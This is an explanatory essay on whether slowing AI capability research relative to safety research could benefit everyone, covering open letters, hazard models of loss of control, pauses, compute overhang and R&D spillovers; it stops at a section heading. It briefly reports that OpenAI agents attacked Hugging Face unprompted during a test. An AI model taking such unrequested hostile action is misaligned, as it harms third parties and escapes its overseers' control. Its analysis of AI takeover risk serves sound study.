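# Could slowing AI capability research relative to safety research make everyone better off?

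## The question and the economics behind it

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence divide their effort between two kinds of research. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, by training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods. Safety research makes systems of a given capability less likely to cause a catastrophe, for instance by working out what happens inside a model or by testing it before release. A company that advances capability faster than its rivals keeps much of the reward, in revenue and standing. But if one of its systems causes a catastrophe, people everywhere bear the harm, and most of them had no say. Each company may therefore move faster, and do less safety research, than it would like the whole industry, including itself, to do. If so, an agreement to slow down together could leave everyone better off, including the companies.

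The reasoning is old, and it also explains why fishing fleets overfish a sea that each captain would rather keep well stocked. In 2026, people inside the AI companies began publicly applying it to themselves.

### Who made the argument in 2026

The software developer Simon Willison dates the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to 28 July. Eventually 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capability might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical means and institutions that would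 let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but left open when anyone should use them to slow development. The Decoder, in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, pointed out that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause.

Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and had signed the July letter. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, though he added that this did not mean halting training. He gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face during a test, without anyone asking them to. His plan has three steps:

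- Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

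Amodei thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on safety work. He also claimed that coordinated pacing would give them that time while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead, which is close to a claim that nobody loses. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements, including speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

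The signatories are well placed to know what pressure they work under, but their testimony cannot settle whether everyone would gain from a slower pace. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), likened the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if all had held back. Two bakeries on one street face the same dilemma when each cuts its prices to win customers. Both would earn more if neither did, but their customers gain from the lower prices. The American Conservative, in *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, made a similar objection, arguing that pacing would shelter large incumbents such as Anthropic from newcomers. The fact that companies would welcome joint restraint is therefore weak evidence by itself that everyone would gain. The case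 for a slower pace has to rest on a harm that competition does to people outside the agreement.

### What prices do, and what happens where there is none

Economists have good reason to be suspicious of claims that everyone could be better off. Suppose that everything people care about has a price, that no buyer or seller is big enough to move the price, and that everyone knows what they are buying. Bakers then keep baking as long as the price of a loaf covers the flour and labour, and customers keep buying as long as a loaf is worth more to them than its price. As a result, bakers make every loaf that is worth more to a customer than it costs to make, and none that is worth less. The same holds in every other market, so no rearrangement can help one person without hurting another. In such an economy, slowing down all bakers could not make everyone better off.

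An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker and isn't reflected in the price. Bakery smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing is an example. The baker keeps baking until the price of another loaf only just covers its flour and labour. Because the baker doesn't count the damage to the washing, the total cost of the last loaf is more than the loaf is worth.

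A little algebra shows how general this is. Suppose a developer chooses a speed *v* to maximise its own net gain *B(v)*, and that its speed imposes an expected harm *D(v)* on others. The slope of *B* is zero at the chosen speed, so slowing by a small amount *d* reduces the developer's gain by only about ½|*B″*|*d*², while it reduces the expected harm to others by about *D′d*. When *d* is small enough, the reduction in harm is larger than the developer's loss, so the others could pay the developer to slow down a little and still come out ahead. This argument doesn't show how much slowing is worthwhile. It also assumes that harm rises with speed, which may not be true, since slower progress can also mean more months of living with a dangerous system.

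AI developers pay for chips, engineers and electricity, but they don't pay the rest of the world for exposing it to the risk of a catastrophe. Competition for recruits may partly make up for this by putting careless developers at a small disadvantage in hiring. Amodei reports that recruits chose Anthropic because of particular responsible practices, and that rival companies then took more interest in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He says the commercial race to the bottom is also very real, and doesn't measure which is stronger.

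Much safety research is a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and nobody can easily shut others out. A street lamp is the usual example. When a company publishes a method for making models safer, its rivals can use it too. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses the same logic to discourage capability research. It proposes that companies publish the work done on part of their computing power, because a company that paid for capability research there would bear the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor, and so would not do it. Sharing the benefit with competitors also weakens the motive for safety research. A company's own interest can therefore lead it to do too much capability research and too little safety research.

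### Better off, and compared with what

To judge whether private choices go wrong, economists compare them with the choices of a planner, an imagined decision-maker who decides what research everyone does and cares about everyone's welfare. Using this benchmark does not require believing that such a planner exists or that any government resembles one.

"Everyone better off" can mean either a Pareto improvement or a potential Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off, as when two children swap sandwiches because each prefers the other's. A potential Pareto improvement is a change whose winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. For example, a bypass may save drivers far more than it costs the café on the old road, but the café may still close without compensation. Read strictly, the title question is about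 a Pareto improvement. Most economic arguments for correcting an externality, including the algebra above, establish only a potential Pareto improvement until someone compensates the losers.

The gap matters here because delay could harm some people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI brings cures forward, a slower pace means that some people die before the cure arrives, and they can't be compensated afterward. They might still gain on balance if the slower pace also lowered their chance of dying in a catastrophe, but that depends on the size of the risk.

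### How a monthly risk becomes a probability

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses hazards to quantify pacing proposals. A hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The catastrophe in his model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. If the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year, the monthly hazards add up to 0.12, which Gan calls the cumulative hazard. The probability of a catastrophe within the year is then 1 − *e*^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen in a later month only if it has not already happened.

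Hazards add up across developers as well as across months. If three companies each run a separate hazard of 1 percent a month, the world faces a hazard of 3 percent a month, or a risk of about 30 percent over a year. Each company, if it looks only at its own systems, sees a yearly risk of about 11 percent.

The same formula can convert a probability back into a cumulative hazard. In its proposal, the AI Futures Project supposed, "for the sake of example", that a full-speed run from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at almost everything takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of AI takeover. Gan built a calibrated model, the takeoff scenario, on those judgments, so the 75 percent is an assumption that nobody has measured. It corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, or nearly 8 percent a month on average. Halving that hazard would lower the probability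 to 50 percent, not 37.5, so when risk is high, a large cut in the hazard reduces the probability by a noticeably smaller proportion.

### Three ways to slow one kind of research relative to another

"Slowing capability research relative to safety research" covers at least three policies with different effects. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) provides a starting point. In the takeoff scenario, a company at full speed puts 50 percent of its compute (its chips and the data centres that run them) into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, and uses the remaining 45 percent to serve customers. The ratio of capability to safety research is therefore ten to one. Each change in the table lowers it to five to one. The new shares are illustrative arithmetic, and the pace follows from the scenario's assumption that research speed varies with the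 square root of the compute used for it.

| Change | Capability share (%) | Safety share (%) | Customer share (%) | Pace of capability gains, same date and capability (full speed = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50 | 5 | 45 | 100 |
| Less capability work | 25 | 5 | 70 | 71 |
| More safety work | 50 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Moving resources between them | 45.8 | 9.2 | 45 | 96 |

Cutting capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives, though they do no more work each month. Expanding safety research with compute taken from customers doesn't change when capabilities arrive, but customers get a reduced service. Moving resources from capability research to safety research leaves customers' current share of compute intact, but they wait longer for better models.

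So adding safety research can slow capability research relative to safety research without cutting it, which means pacing can involve more than delaying releases. In the takeoff scenario, Gan caps the services that customers may lose at 11.5 percent of what they would receive during a full-speed takeoff. Within that cap, extra safety research done at customers' expense and concentrated early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule he tested that also cuts capability research lowers that probability by less than one additional percentage point. These results apply only to that scenario and cap, and cuts to capability research matter more when the cap is higher.

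Nick Bostrom proposed the underlying idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), a philosopher's survey of how humanity might end. Under what he called differential technological development, societies should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. On this view, the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall speed of progress. Gan describes his own allocation problem as a quantitative form of this idea. The idea is hard to apply to AI because the same companies, and often the same experiments, produce both the dangerous technology and the protection against it. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two.

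### In principle and in practice

People in this debate often treat two questions as one. The first is whether, given the true facts about AI risk, some other mix of capability and safety research could leave people better off than the mix companies choose for themselves. The second is whether anyone could find that mix and make companies keep to it. A person can consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company Safe Superintelligence, leaned this way in a comment he made when signing *Pacing the Frontier*. He called the problem real and warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

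At the end of 2026, it was still unclear how to put pacing into practice. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, a policy commentary from November, Anton Leicht (2026) complained that nobody knows what pacing means or how to turn it into rules. Extra time is also worth having only if safety research during that time reduces the danger, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. If safety research is productive, a short delay makes AI much safer, but if it is weak, keeping the danger within the same limit could take years of delay. A regulator has to write the rule before knowing which is true.

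## How capability and safety research together set the risk

Slowing capability research can lower or raise the total risk. It gives safety researchers more time before each stronger model arrives, but it also adds months of exposure to existing models. Which effect is larger depends on what makes up the monthly hazard and how capability and safety research each change it.

### State hazard and step hazard

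AI development carries two kinds of risk. State hazard accrues with time spent at a level of capability because, as Gan puts it, a model in use has repeated opportunities to act against its developers' intentions or to help someone misuse it. Step hazard accrues with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model creates something whose properties nobody knows yet. A warehouse full of fireworks is dangerous in the same two ways. It can catch fire on any day, and carrying in each new crate adds a risk that doesn't depend on how often crates arrive.

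Before any safety research, the monthly hazard is *h* + *kv*, where *h* is the state hazard per month at the current level, *k* is the step hazard of one unit of capability, and *v* is the pace in units of capability per month. Doubling the pace doubles *kv* but halves the number of months a given gain takes, so the total step hazard over that gain stays the same and the total state hazard halves. Without safety research, going slower therefore only adds risk. For example, if *h* is 0.02 a month, *k* is 0.1, and one unit of capability takes five months, the cumulative hazard over that unit is 5 × 0.02 + 0.1, or 0.2. At half the pace, it is 10 × 0.02 + 0.1, or 0.3.

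Safety research changes this by building up knowledge, which Gan treats as a stock, *S*, that protects against every later model. The full equation is

hazard per month = (*h* + *kv*) × *e*^(−*S*)

He measures *S* by the protection it gives, so adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. In the equation, raising *S* lowers state and step hazard in the same proportion. This is a strong assumption, because a method that catches a misbehaving model in use might do little to make training the next one safer.

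Researchers learn month by month, so at a slower pace they know more when each new level arrives. Suppose *S* grows by 0.086 a month in the earlier example, where a gain takes either five months or ten. The gain's cumulative hazard is now 0.16 at the faster pace and 0.20 at the slower one, so slowing down still makes it more dangerous. But researchers learn twice as much in ten months as in five, which makes every later hazard about a third lower. If later gains would carry a cumulative hazard of 1.0 without the knowledge from this stage, slowing down lowers the total from 0.81 to 0.62. If they would carry only 0.1, slowing down raises the total slightly, from 0.23 to 0.24. A slower pace therefore adds danger now and reduces it later, and it lowers the total only when later gains would be dangerous enough.

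### The takeoff scenario

Gan's takeoff scenario assigns numbers to this equation. It measures capability on a scale from 0, when AI fully automates coding, to 1, when AI beats top human experts at almost everything. In the full-speed run already described, going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

In the scenario, capability takes 15 months to reach the halfway mark and only three more to reach the end, because research keeps speeding up. Compute doubles every six months, so companies have eight times as much by month 18. Since research speed varies with the square root of compute, this alone makes research 2.8 times as fast. AI models also do much of the research, and for the same compute, the models at the end do it ten times as fast as those at the start. Together, these two effects make research 28 times as fast.

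Those last three months contain three quarters of the danger. Even after accounting for what safety researchers have learned, the monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 when the run begins to 1.20 when it finishes. The hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate, not a probability. If it stayed at 1.20 for a whole month, the probability of a catastrophe in that month would be 1 − *e*^(−1.20), or about 70 percent.

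Safety knowledge grows by 0.086 a month at the usual level of effort, and each month's growth lowers every later hazard by about 8 percent. At that rate, researchers need eight months to halve the hazard. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because companies also learn from studying the models they already run, and that the other half varies with the square root of the share of compute used for safety research. Companies that put all their compute into safety research would therefore learn only 2.7 times as fast and need about three months for each halving.

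Some of these numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, some are Gan's own assumptions, and he chose the rest to make the equation match the project's judgments.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the run at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75 percent | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Probability under a strict safety regime | 40 percent | AI Futures Project's judgment |
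| Shares of compute for capability, safety and customers | 50, 5 and 45 percent | Gan's assumption |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Split between state and step hazard at full speed | Equal | Gan's assumption |
| Part of the hazard in the second half of the capability scale | Three quarters | Gan's assumption |
| Growth of safety knowledge | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40 percent |
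| Overall scale of the hazard | 1.39 over the run | Fitted to the 75 percent |

The rate at which safety research reduces hazard, 0.086 a month, matters most for pacing, and Gan derives it from a judgment by the AI Futures Project. The project judged that having outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government cap it would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan represents this regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the run, during which compute stops growing and safety research continues as usual. He then solves for the rate at which such a pause gives 40 percent. At 0.086 a month, a year of safety research multiplies all later hazard by *e*^(−12 × 0.086), or 0.36, which lowers the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. The pause itself adds 0.02, and the total of 0.51 corresponds to a probability of 40 percent.

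The 0.086 figure comes from someone's judgment that a year of restraint would work well, so citing the takeoff scenario as evidence that a pause lowers risk would be circular. The scenario is more useful for working out what else follows if that judgment is right, such as when a pause should come and what could undermine it.

The 75 percent is also higher than other estimates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) notes that the forecasters at Samotsvety gave 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan therefore treats 75 percent as the top of a range and uses 25 percent as a lower case. In the lower case, the strict regime reduces the probability to 10 percent. This cuts the cumulative hazard by about the same proportion as in the 75 percent case, so the learning rate hardly changes.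 The length of the run is uncertain too. In the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for this stretch, the medians range from 9 to 18 months, but the 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

Whether slowing capability research lowers the risk depends on how much people learn from safety research. If companies cut capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of compute and keep safety research at 5 percent, the run takes 30 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 47 percent. If nobody learned anything from safety research, and the hazard were rescaled so that the probability at full speed was still 75 percent, the same cut and delay would raise the probability to about 80 percent.

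### When a pause pays

A pause is the simplest kind of slowdown to analyse. While capability stands still there is no step hazard, but state hazard and safety research both continue. Suppose that after the pause companies resume the path they would have followed without it, at the same pace. A month's pause then lowers the total risk if what safety researchers learn in that month reduces the hazard on the rest of the path by more than the state hazard added by waiting.

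A month's learning of 0.086 removes about 8.2 percent of the remaining hazard. Suppose the current models carry a state hazard of 0.02 a month. If the remaining cumulative hazard is 1.0, a month's pause removes about 0.082 and adds only 0.02, so it lowers the probability of a catastrophe over the rest of the run from 63 to 61 percent. If the remaining hazard is only 0.2, the pause removes about 0.016, which is less than the 0.02 it adds, so companies would face less of this risk if they carried on.

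Dividing through by the learning rate gives a rule of thumb. At a learning rate of 0.086 a month, a pause lowers the risk when the remaining hazard is more than about 12 times the monthly hazard of standing still. Gan shows that the length of the pause doesn't affect whether it raises or lowers the risk. A longer pause at the same point only makes the change larger, with diminishing returns if the pause lowers the risk.

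In the takeoff scenario, a pause at the start passes this test easily. The remaining hazard is 1.39 and the hazard of standing still is only 0.0024 a month, so the ratio is nearly 600. The ratio then falls, slowly at first. By month 15 the models are dangerous enough that the hazard of standing still is about 0.05 a month. From month 15.9 a pause raises the total risk, because companies would be keeping a very dangerous model in use for longer to make a short remaining period safer. What companies do with the compute freed by the pause shifts this date a little. If they move it into safety research, a pause lowers the total risk until month 16.7. If they give all their compute to customers, learning runs at half its usual speed and a pause stops lowering the total risk at month 14.8.

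People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on the result of this test. Halving every hazard in the scenario halves both the hazard a pause removes and the hazard it adds, so it doesn't change which is larger. A pause stops reducing the cumulative hazard in the same month in the 25 percent case as in the 75 percent case. But a month's pause at the start lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117 in the 75 percent case and by only about 0.024 in the 25 percent case, which might not be enough to justify the delay.

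The test depends on whether the danger ends when the run ends. In the baseline, Gan assumes that it does, for example because very capable AI still under control could help to align its successors. If the danger continues, more hazard lies ahead at every date, and slowing progress late in the run becomes more attractive. One proposal would make companies do AI research with models many months old, which slows progress mainly towards the end. When this rule delays progress by at most a year, it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 7 percentage points in the baseline, and by 30 points if the final model's state hazard persists after the run. If people learn nothing from safety research, the rule raises the probability by 17 points.

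### The case for going faster

Some economists think concern for humanity's survival is usually a reason to speed up technology. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model in which the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. The cumulative hazard is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. Faster progress shortens the time at every level and so lowers the total.

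On this view, standing still is the worst choice. Even a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year gives a 63 percent probability of catastrophe over a thousand years, and the probability approaches 100 percent over longer periods. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and a world that kept repeating that century would presumably end in catastrophe eventually.

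The argument holds only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, because otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to fall because, as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. If this effect is strong enough, the hazard first rises with technology and then falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea that some harms, such as pollution, first grow and then shrink as countries develop. Faster growth makes the safe period arrive sooner. The prospect of a richer future also gives people a reason to be more careful now, since they have more to lose.

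The philosopher David Thorstad criticised an earlier version of this model. According to an online *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he objected that the model treated consumption as the source of the danger, when technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. In the 2024 version, technology raises the hazard, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that they believe this version withstands his criticism. The change does answer his point about the source of the danger, but the hazard still falls only because a planner buys enough safety, and AI companies that bear a small part of the risk have much less reason to buy it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that sufficiently extreme policy failures can make faster growth more dangerous.

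Another doubt comes from a commenter in the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, who suspected that the argument fails if the risk peaks high enough. In the simple model, a higher peak only strengthens the case for getting past it quickly. The doubt is reasonable if waiting would lower the peak. Whether it would lower the peak depends on where safety comes from.

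Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster progress is disastrous. The hazard at time *t* is the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1 + *t*)², a factor that falls over time regardless of how fast technology advances. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative hazard over all future time is 2, and humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

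In Gan's equation, as in this example, safety knowledge grows every month whether or not capability does. If researchers instead learned how to make a model safe only by building it, safety knowledge would depend on the level of capability alone. Slowing down would then add no protection at any level, state hazard would last longer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion would hold in the takeoff scenario too. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether safety knowledge grows with time or with capability. It probably grows with both, because researchers can spend extra months studying an existing model, but some of what they need to know may appear only in stronger ones.

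Their result also concerns a balanced acceleration, in which every technology that affects risk speeds up together. They point out that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well lower the risk more than changing the speed of all research. Gan notes that they model the speed of technology, while moving compute between capability and safety research changes its direction. Their argument is therefore strongest against a general slowdown that also slows safety research.

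Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speed has an ambiguous effect on risk if the danger comes from making advances rather than from living with them afterward. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, though never doing them would avoid it.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, revised 2025) concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". This means that stopping is not automatically safe, but technology could still grow too fast. Whether AI is now advancing faster than the safest rate is a separate question that depends on how much safety researchers learn in a month.

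### Compute that piles up during a pause

If companies keep installing chips during a pause in capability research, they will have far more compute when the pause ends than when it began, and progress may jump. People in the field call this accumulated compute an overhang. The AI Futures Project fears that if countries agree to leave compute idle, capability could rise sharply as soon as the agreement lapses.

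In the takeoff scenario, companies have four times as much compute after a year's pause. If they put the usual half of it into capability research when they restart, they advance twice as fast as they would have without the pause. A 12-month pause at the start therefore gives safety researchers an extra year before the first new gain in capability, but only 5.2 extra months before the most dangerous models arrive at the end of the run.

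Under Gan's equation, the rush after the pause does not itself add risk and can reduce it, because companies spend less time at each dangerous level. If safety research again teaches nothing, Gan calculates that a year's pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while companies wait, and that the faster progress afterwards removes 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls by nearly 5 percentage points. A pause at month 15, when the models are already dangerous, raises the probability by nearly 8 points.

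This benefit of rushing depends on step hazard being strictly proportional to the pace. A rush may raise the hazard by more than that, for instance if companies skip tests or governments have no time to react. If the monthly step hazard were *kv*² instead of *kv*, doubling the pace would double the step hazard of the same gain in capability, and a jump after the pause could undo what the pause had achieved. Nobody has measured which formula is closer to the truth, so the benefit should get little weight in a decision to pause.

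A better reply to the overhang objection is that the restart can be slow too. Compute quadruples during a year's pause, so a company that then puts 12.5 percent of it into capability research, instead of 50, follows its original path exactly, but one year late. If companies in the takeoff scenario pause for a year at the start, move the freed compute into safety research, and then restart this way, the probability of catastrophe is 15 percent. It is 20 percent if a similar pause begins six weeks into the run and companies restart at the full share. Most of the benefit therefore survives an uncontrolled restart in this scenario, provided that the rush itself adds no danger. A controlled restart would require companies to keep accepting a limit after the pause officially ends.

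### Safety research that needs stronger models

Safety researchers may learn little about dangerous models by studying weak ones. A model that cannot deceive its testers gives them little practice at catching deception. Amodei argues that today's models have already made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If that continues, a pause may be more useful later in AI development, as Bostrom has also suggested. Methods developed on one model may also stop working on a stronger one.

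Gan tests this objection by placing a 12-month pause at different points in the run. During the pause, compute from capability research goes to safety research, and afterwards companies restart slowly enough to follow their original path. He also varies how productive safety research becomes by the end of the run, and how much knowledge from the start is still useful by then. The probability at full speed is 75 percent in every row of the table.

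| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to begin the pause | Probability of catastrophe, pause at the start (%) | Probability of catastrophe, pause at the best month (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Three times | All | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 31 | 31 |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 30 | 27 |

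Better safety research later on does not by itself justify waiting to pause, because knowledge gained at the start reduces risk throughout the run. Waiting brings a noticeable gain only when early knowledge also loses much of its value, and even then the gain is about three percentage points. That loss of value roughly doubles the probability of catastrophe that remains after a pause, and choosing a better date for the pause offsets only a little of that increase.

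All four rows use the same learning rate at the start of the run, 0.086 a month, so they do not cover the case in which early safety research is almost useless. The pause test covers that case. The hazard of waiting is so low at the start of the run that a pause reduces the total risk as long as researchers learn more than about 0.0017 a month, a fiftieth of the fitted rate. But a pause that barely passes the test lowers the risk very little. If researchers learned 0.01 a month, a year's pause at the start, with compute standing still, would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 71 percent. At the fitted rate, the same pause would lower it to 40 percent.

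Waiting for stronger models also risks waiting too long. In the takeoff scenario, capability reaches the halfway mark at month 15.1, and less than a month later, pausing with the usual safety effort starts to raise the total risk. A regulator wanting to study the strongest models that are still safe to hold would have to recognise that moment within weeks, while capability was advancing faster than ever.

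## Why developers leave part of the risk out of their decisions

A company may have little reason to slow down even when doing so would lower the total risk, because its rivals and the public get most of the added safety. A small numerical example shows how much faster than the best pace for everyone a company might choose to go, and when it would instead go too slowly.

### Three labs and a planner

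Suppose three AI labs each choose how much effort *x* to put into capability research. The numbers are illustrative, and gains and losses are in the same unit of money. A lab gains 10*x* − *x*²/2 from its own effort, so its first units are worth nearly 10 each and later ones less. Each unit of effort, at any lab, adds 0.1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that costs each lab 1,000 and the public 5,000. Each unit also brings the public 3 in benefits that the labs can't charge for, such as new medicines that other companies develop with AI.

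When a lab considers one more unit of effort, it compares a gain of 10 − *x* with an extra 0.1 percent chance of losing 1,000, which is an expected loss of 1. It keeps adding effort until the two are equal, at *x* = 9. The other labs' efforts don't affect this choice, because they change neither the gain nor the expected loss from the extra unit. With three labs at 9, total effort is 27 and the chance of a catastrophe is 2.7 percent.

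The planner counts everyone's losses. In a catastrophe, the three labs together lose 3,000 and the public loses 5,000, so each unit of effort adds 8 to the expected loss. The planner also counts the public's benefit of 3 per unit. It therefore adds effort until 10 − *x* + 3 = 8, which gives 5 units per lab and a 1.5 percent chance of a catastrophe.

If every lab chooses *x*, the total value to the labs and the public is 3(10*x* − *x*²/2) + 9*x* − 24*x*, or 15*x* − 1.5*x*². The table compares four ways of choosing *x*.

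| Who decides | Expected loss counted per unit | Effort per lab | Chance of catastrophe (%) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab, ignoring the catastrophe | 0 | 10 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Each lab for itself | 1 | 9 | 2.7 | 13.5 |
| The three labs together | 3 | 7 | 2.1 | 31.5 |
| The planner | 8 | 5 | 1.5 | 37.5 |

Each lab leaves out 7 of the 8 units of expected loss that its effort causes. Of those 7, 2 fall on the other labs and 5 on the public. An agreement among the labs would make them count the harm they do to each other, but they would still have no reason to count the harm to the public, so they would choose an effort level of 7. Similarly, the common rule in Gan's model of competing labs maximises the labs' joint payoff. Gan points out that this differs from what is best for society, because it leaves out customers' gains and outsiders' losses.

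Moving from the labs' own choices to the planner's raises the total value by 24, but the total doesn't show who gains. The example also doesn't support stopping research, since that would bring the total value to 0 and leave people worse off on balance than they are with three uncoordinated labs.

### The benefits that companies leave out

Economists usually worry that companies do too little research. A company that invents something pays for the work, but customers, imitators and later inventors enjoy much of the benefit. This is the strongest economic objection to slowing capability research, because it implies that companies left to themselves already do less of it than would be best for society.

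The example already contains this effect in the public's benefit of 3. If that benefit is *b* instead, the planner chooses 2 + *b*, while the labs still choose 9. At *b* = 7, the benefit that the labs leave out equals the expected loss they leave out, so their choice is right. Above 7, they do too little research. At *b* = 9, for example, the planner chooses 11 units for each lab, even though this raises the chance of a catastrophe to 3.3 percent. Whether companies do too much capability research therefore depends on whether the expected loss they leave out is larger than the benefit they leave out.

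There is a lot of evidence that the benefits companies leave out are large. Other companies can learn from a company's research, but it can also take away their customers. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) separated these two effects using data up to 2015 on 1,985 American companies. It used patents to measure how similar the companies' technology was, and sales to measure how similar their markets were. Research by companies with similar technology raised a company's market value, while research by its market rivals lowered it.

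The learning effect was larger than the rivalry effect. The researchers estimated that an additional dollar of research and development (R&D) returns 57.7 percent to society and 13.6 percent to the company that pays for it. The social return was about four times the private return, compared with about three times in the earlier study whose method they used. They also warned that if rivalry had outweighed learning, the conventional view that companies do too little research could have been wrong even without any catastrophe.

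*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) estimates these returns without tracing each spillover, by considering what would happen if the whole economy stopped innovating for one year and then resumed the same projects. The pause would save a year's R&D spending, about 2.7 percent of national income in the United States, but income would be about 1.8 percent lower in every later year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the present value of that permanent loss is 36 percent of a year's income, or about 13 times the saving.

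This first calculation assumes that all growth comes from R&D and that the benefits arrive at once. Even after allowing for delays, investment in new equipment and other sources of progress, Jones and Summers found it difficult to get an average return below $4 per dollar. Including better health, benefits to other countries and improvements that official statistics miss could raise the return above $20.

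Studies of government research also find high social returns. ITIF's *CHIPS Act Could Boost US Productivity* (2025), a think-tank commentary, reports an estimate by the economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens that US government R&D outside defence has a social return of 140 to 210 percent. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* finds that such high figures broadly agree with the evidence on private and total R&D.

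The newest estimate of the gap between social and private returns is even higher, but it depends heavily on the method. Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, calculates that the social return to R&D at American companies that patent is 6.24 times the private return. Earlier studies treated the sales that an innovator takes from its rivals as a transfer. Okumura objects that when workers move from a company with a high markup (a high price relative to cost) to one with a low markup, the economy loses some of the value they produced. Applying the older method to the same economy gives a ratio of only 2.62, mainly because that method counts the output that rivals lose as a gain to the innovator.

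Okumura also finds that the result depends on knowledge spreading between companies. Without that spread, over 90 percent of the R&D by companies with less than 5 percent of their market would return less to society than it costs. In AI, the spread of knowledge can also spread danger, because a rival that copies a method for training stronger models benefits from it but may also build another system that could cause a catastrophe.

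A bigger problem with applying these estimates to AI is that they come from a period without a catastrophe of the kind in question. National income over that period reflects the harms research has already done, but not the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The estimates are therefore some evidence of how much the public benefits from research, but almost none of the expected loss that should be weighed against that benefit.

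They still make it harder to justify slowing down. In the example, a lab earns 10 per unit of effort before costs. If society's benefit were four times that, the public's share would be 30, far above the threshold of 7. If each unit still added 0.1 percentage point of risk, the labs would do too much research only if a catastrophe cost the public more than 28,000, instead of 5,000. Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction may find a much larger loss plausible, but someone who expects at worst a serious accident may conclude that AI companies do too little research, like companies in other industries.

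### Why safety findings are worth more than a lab will pay

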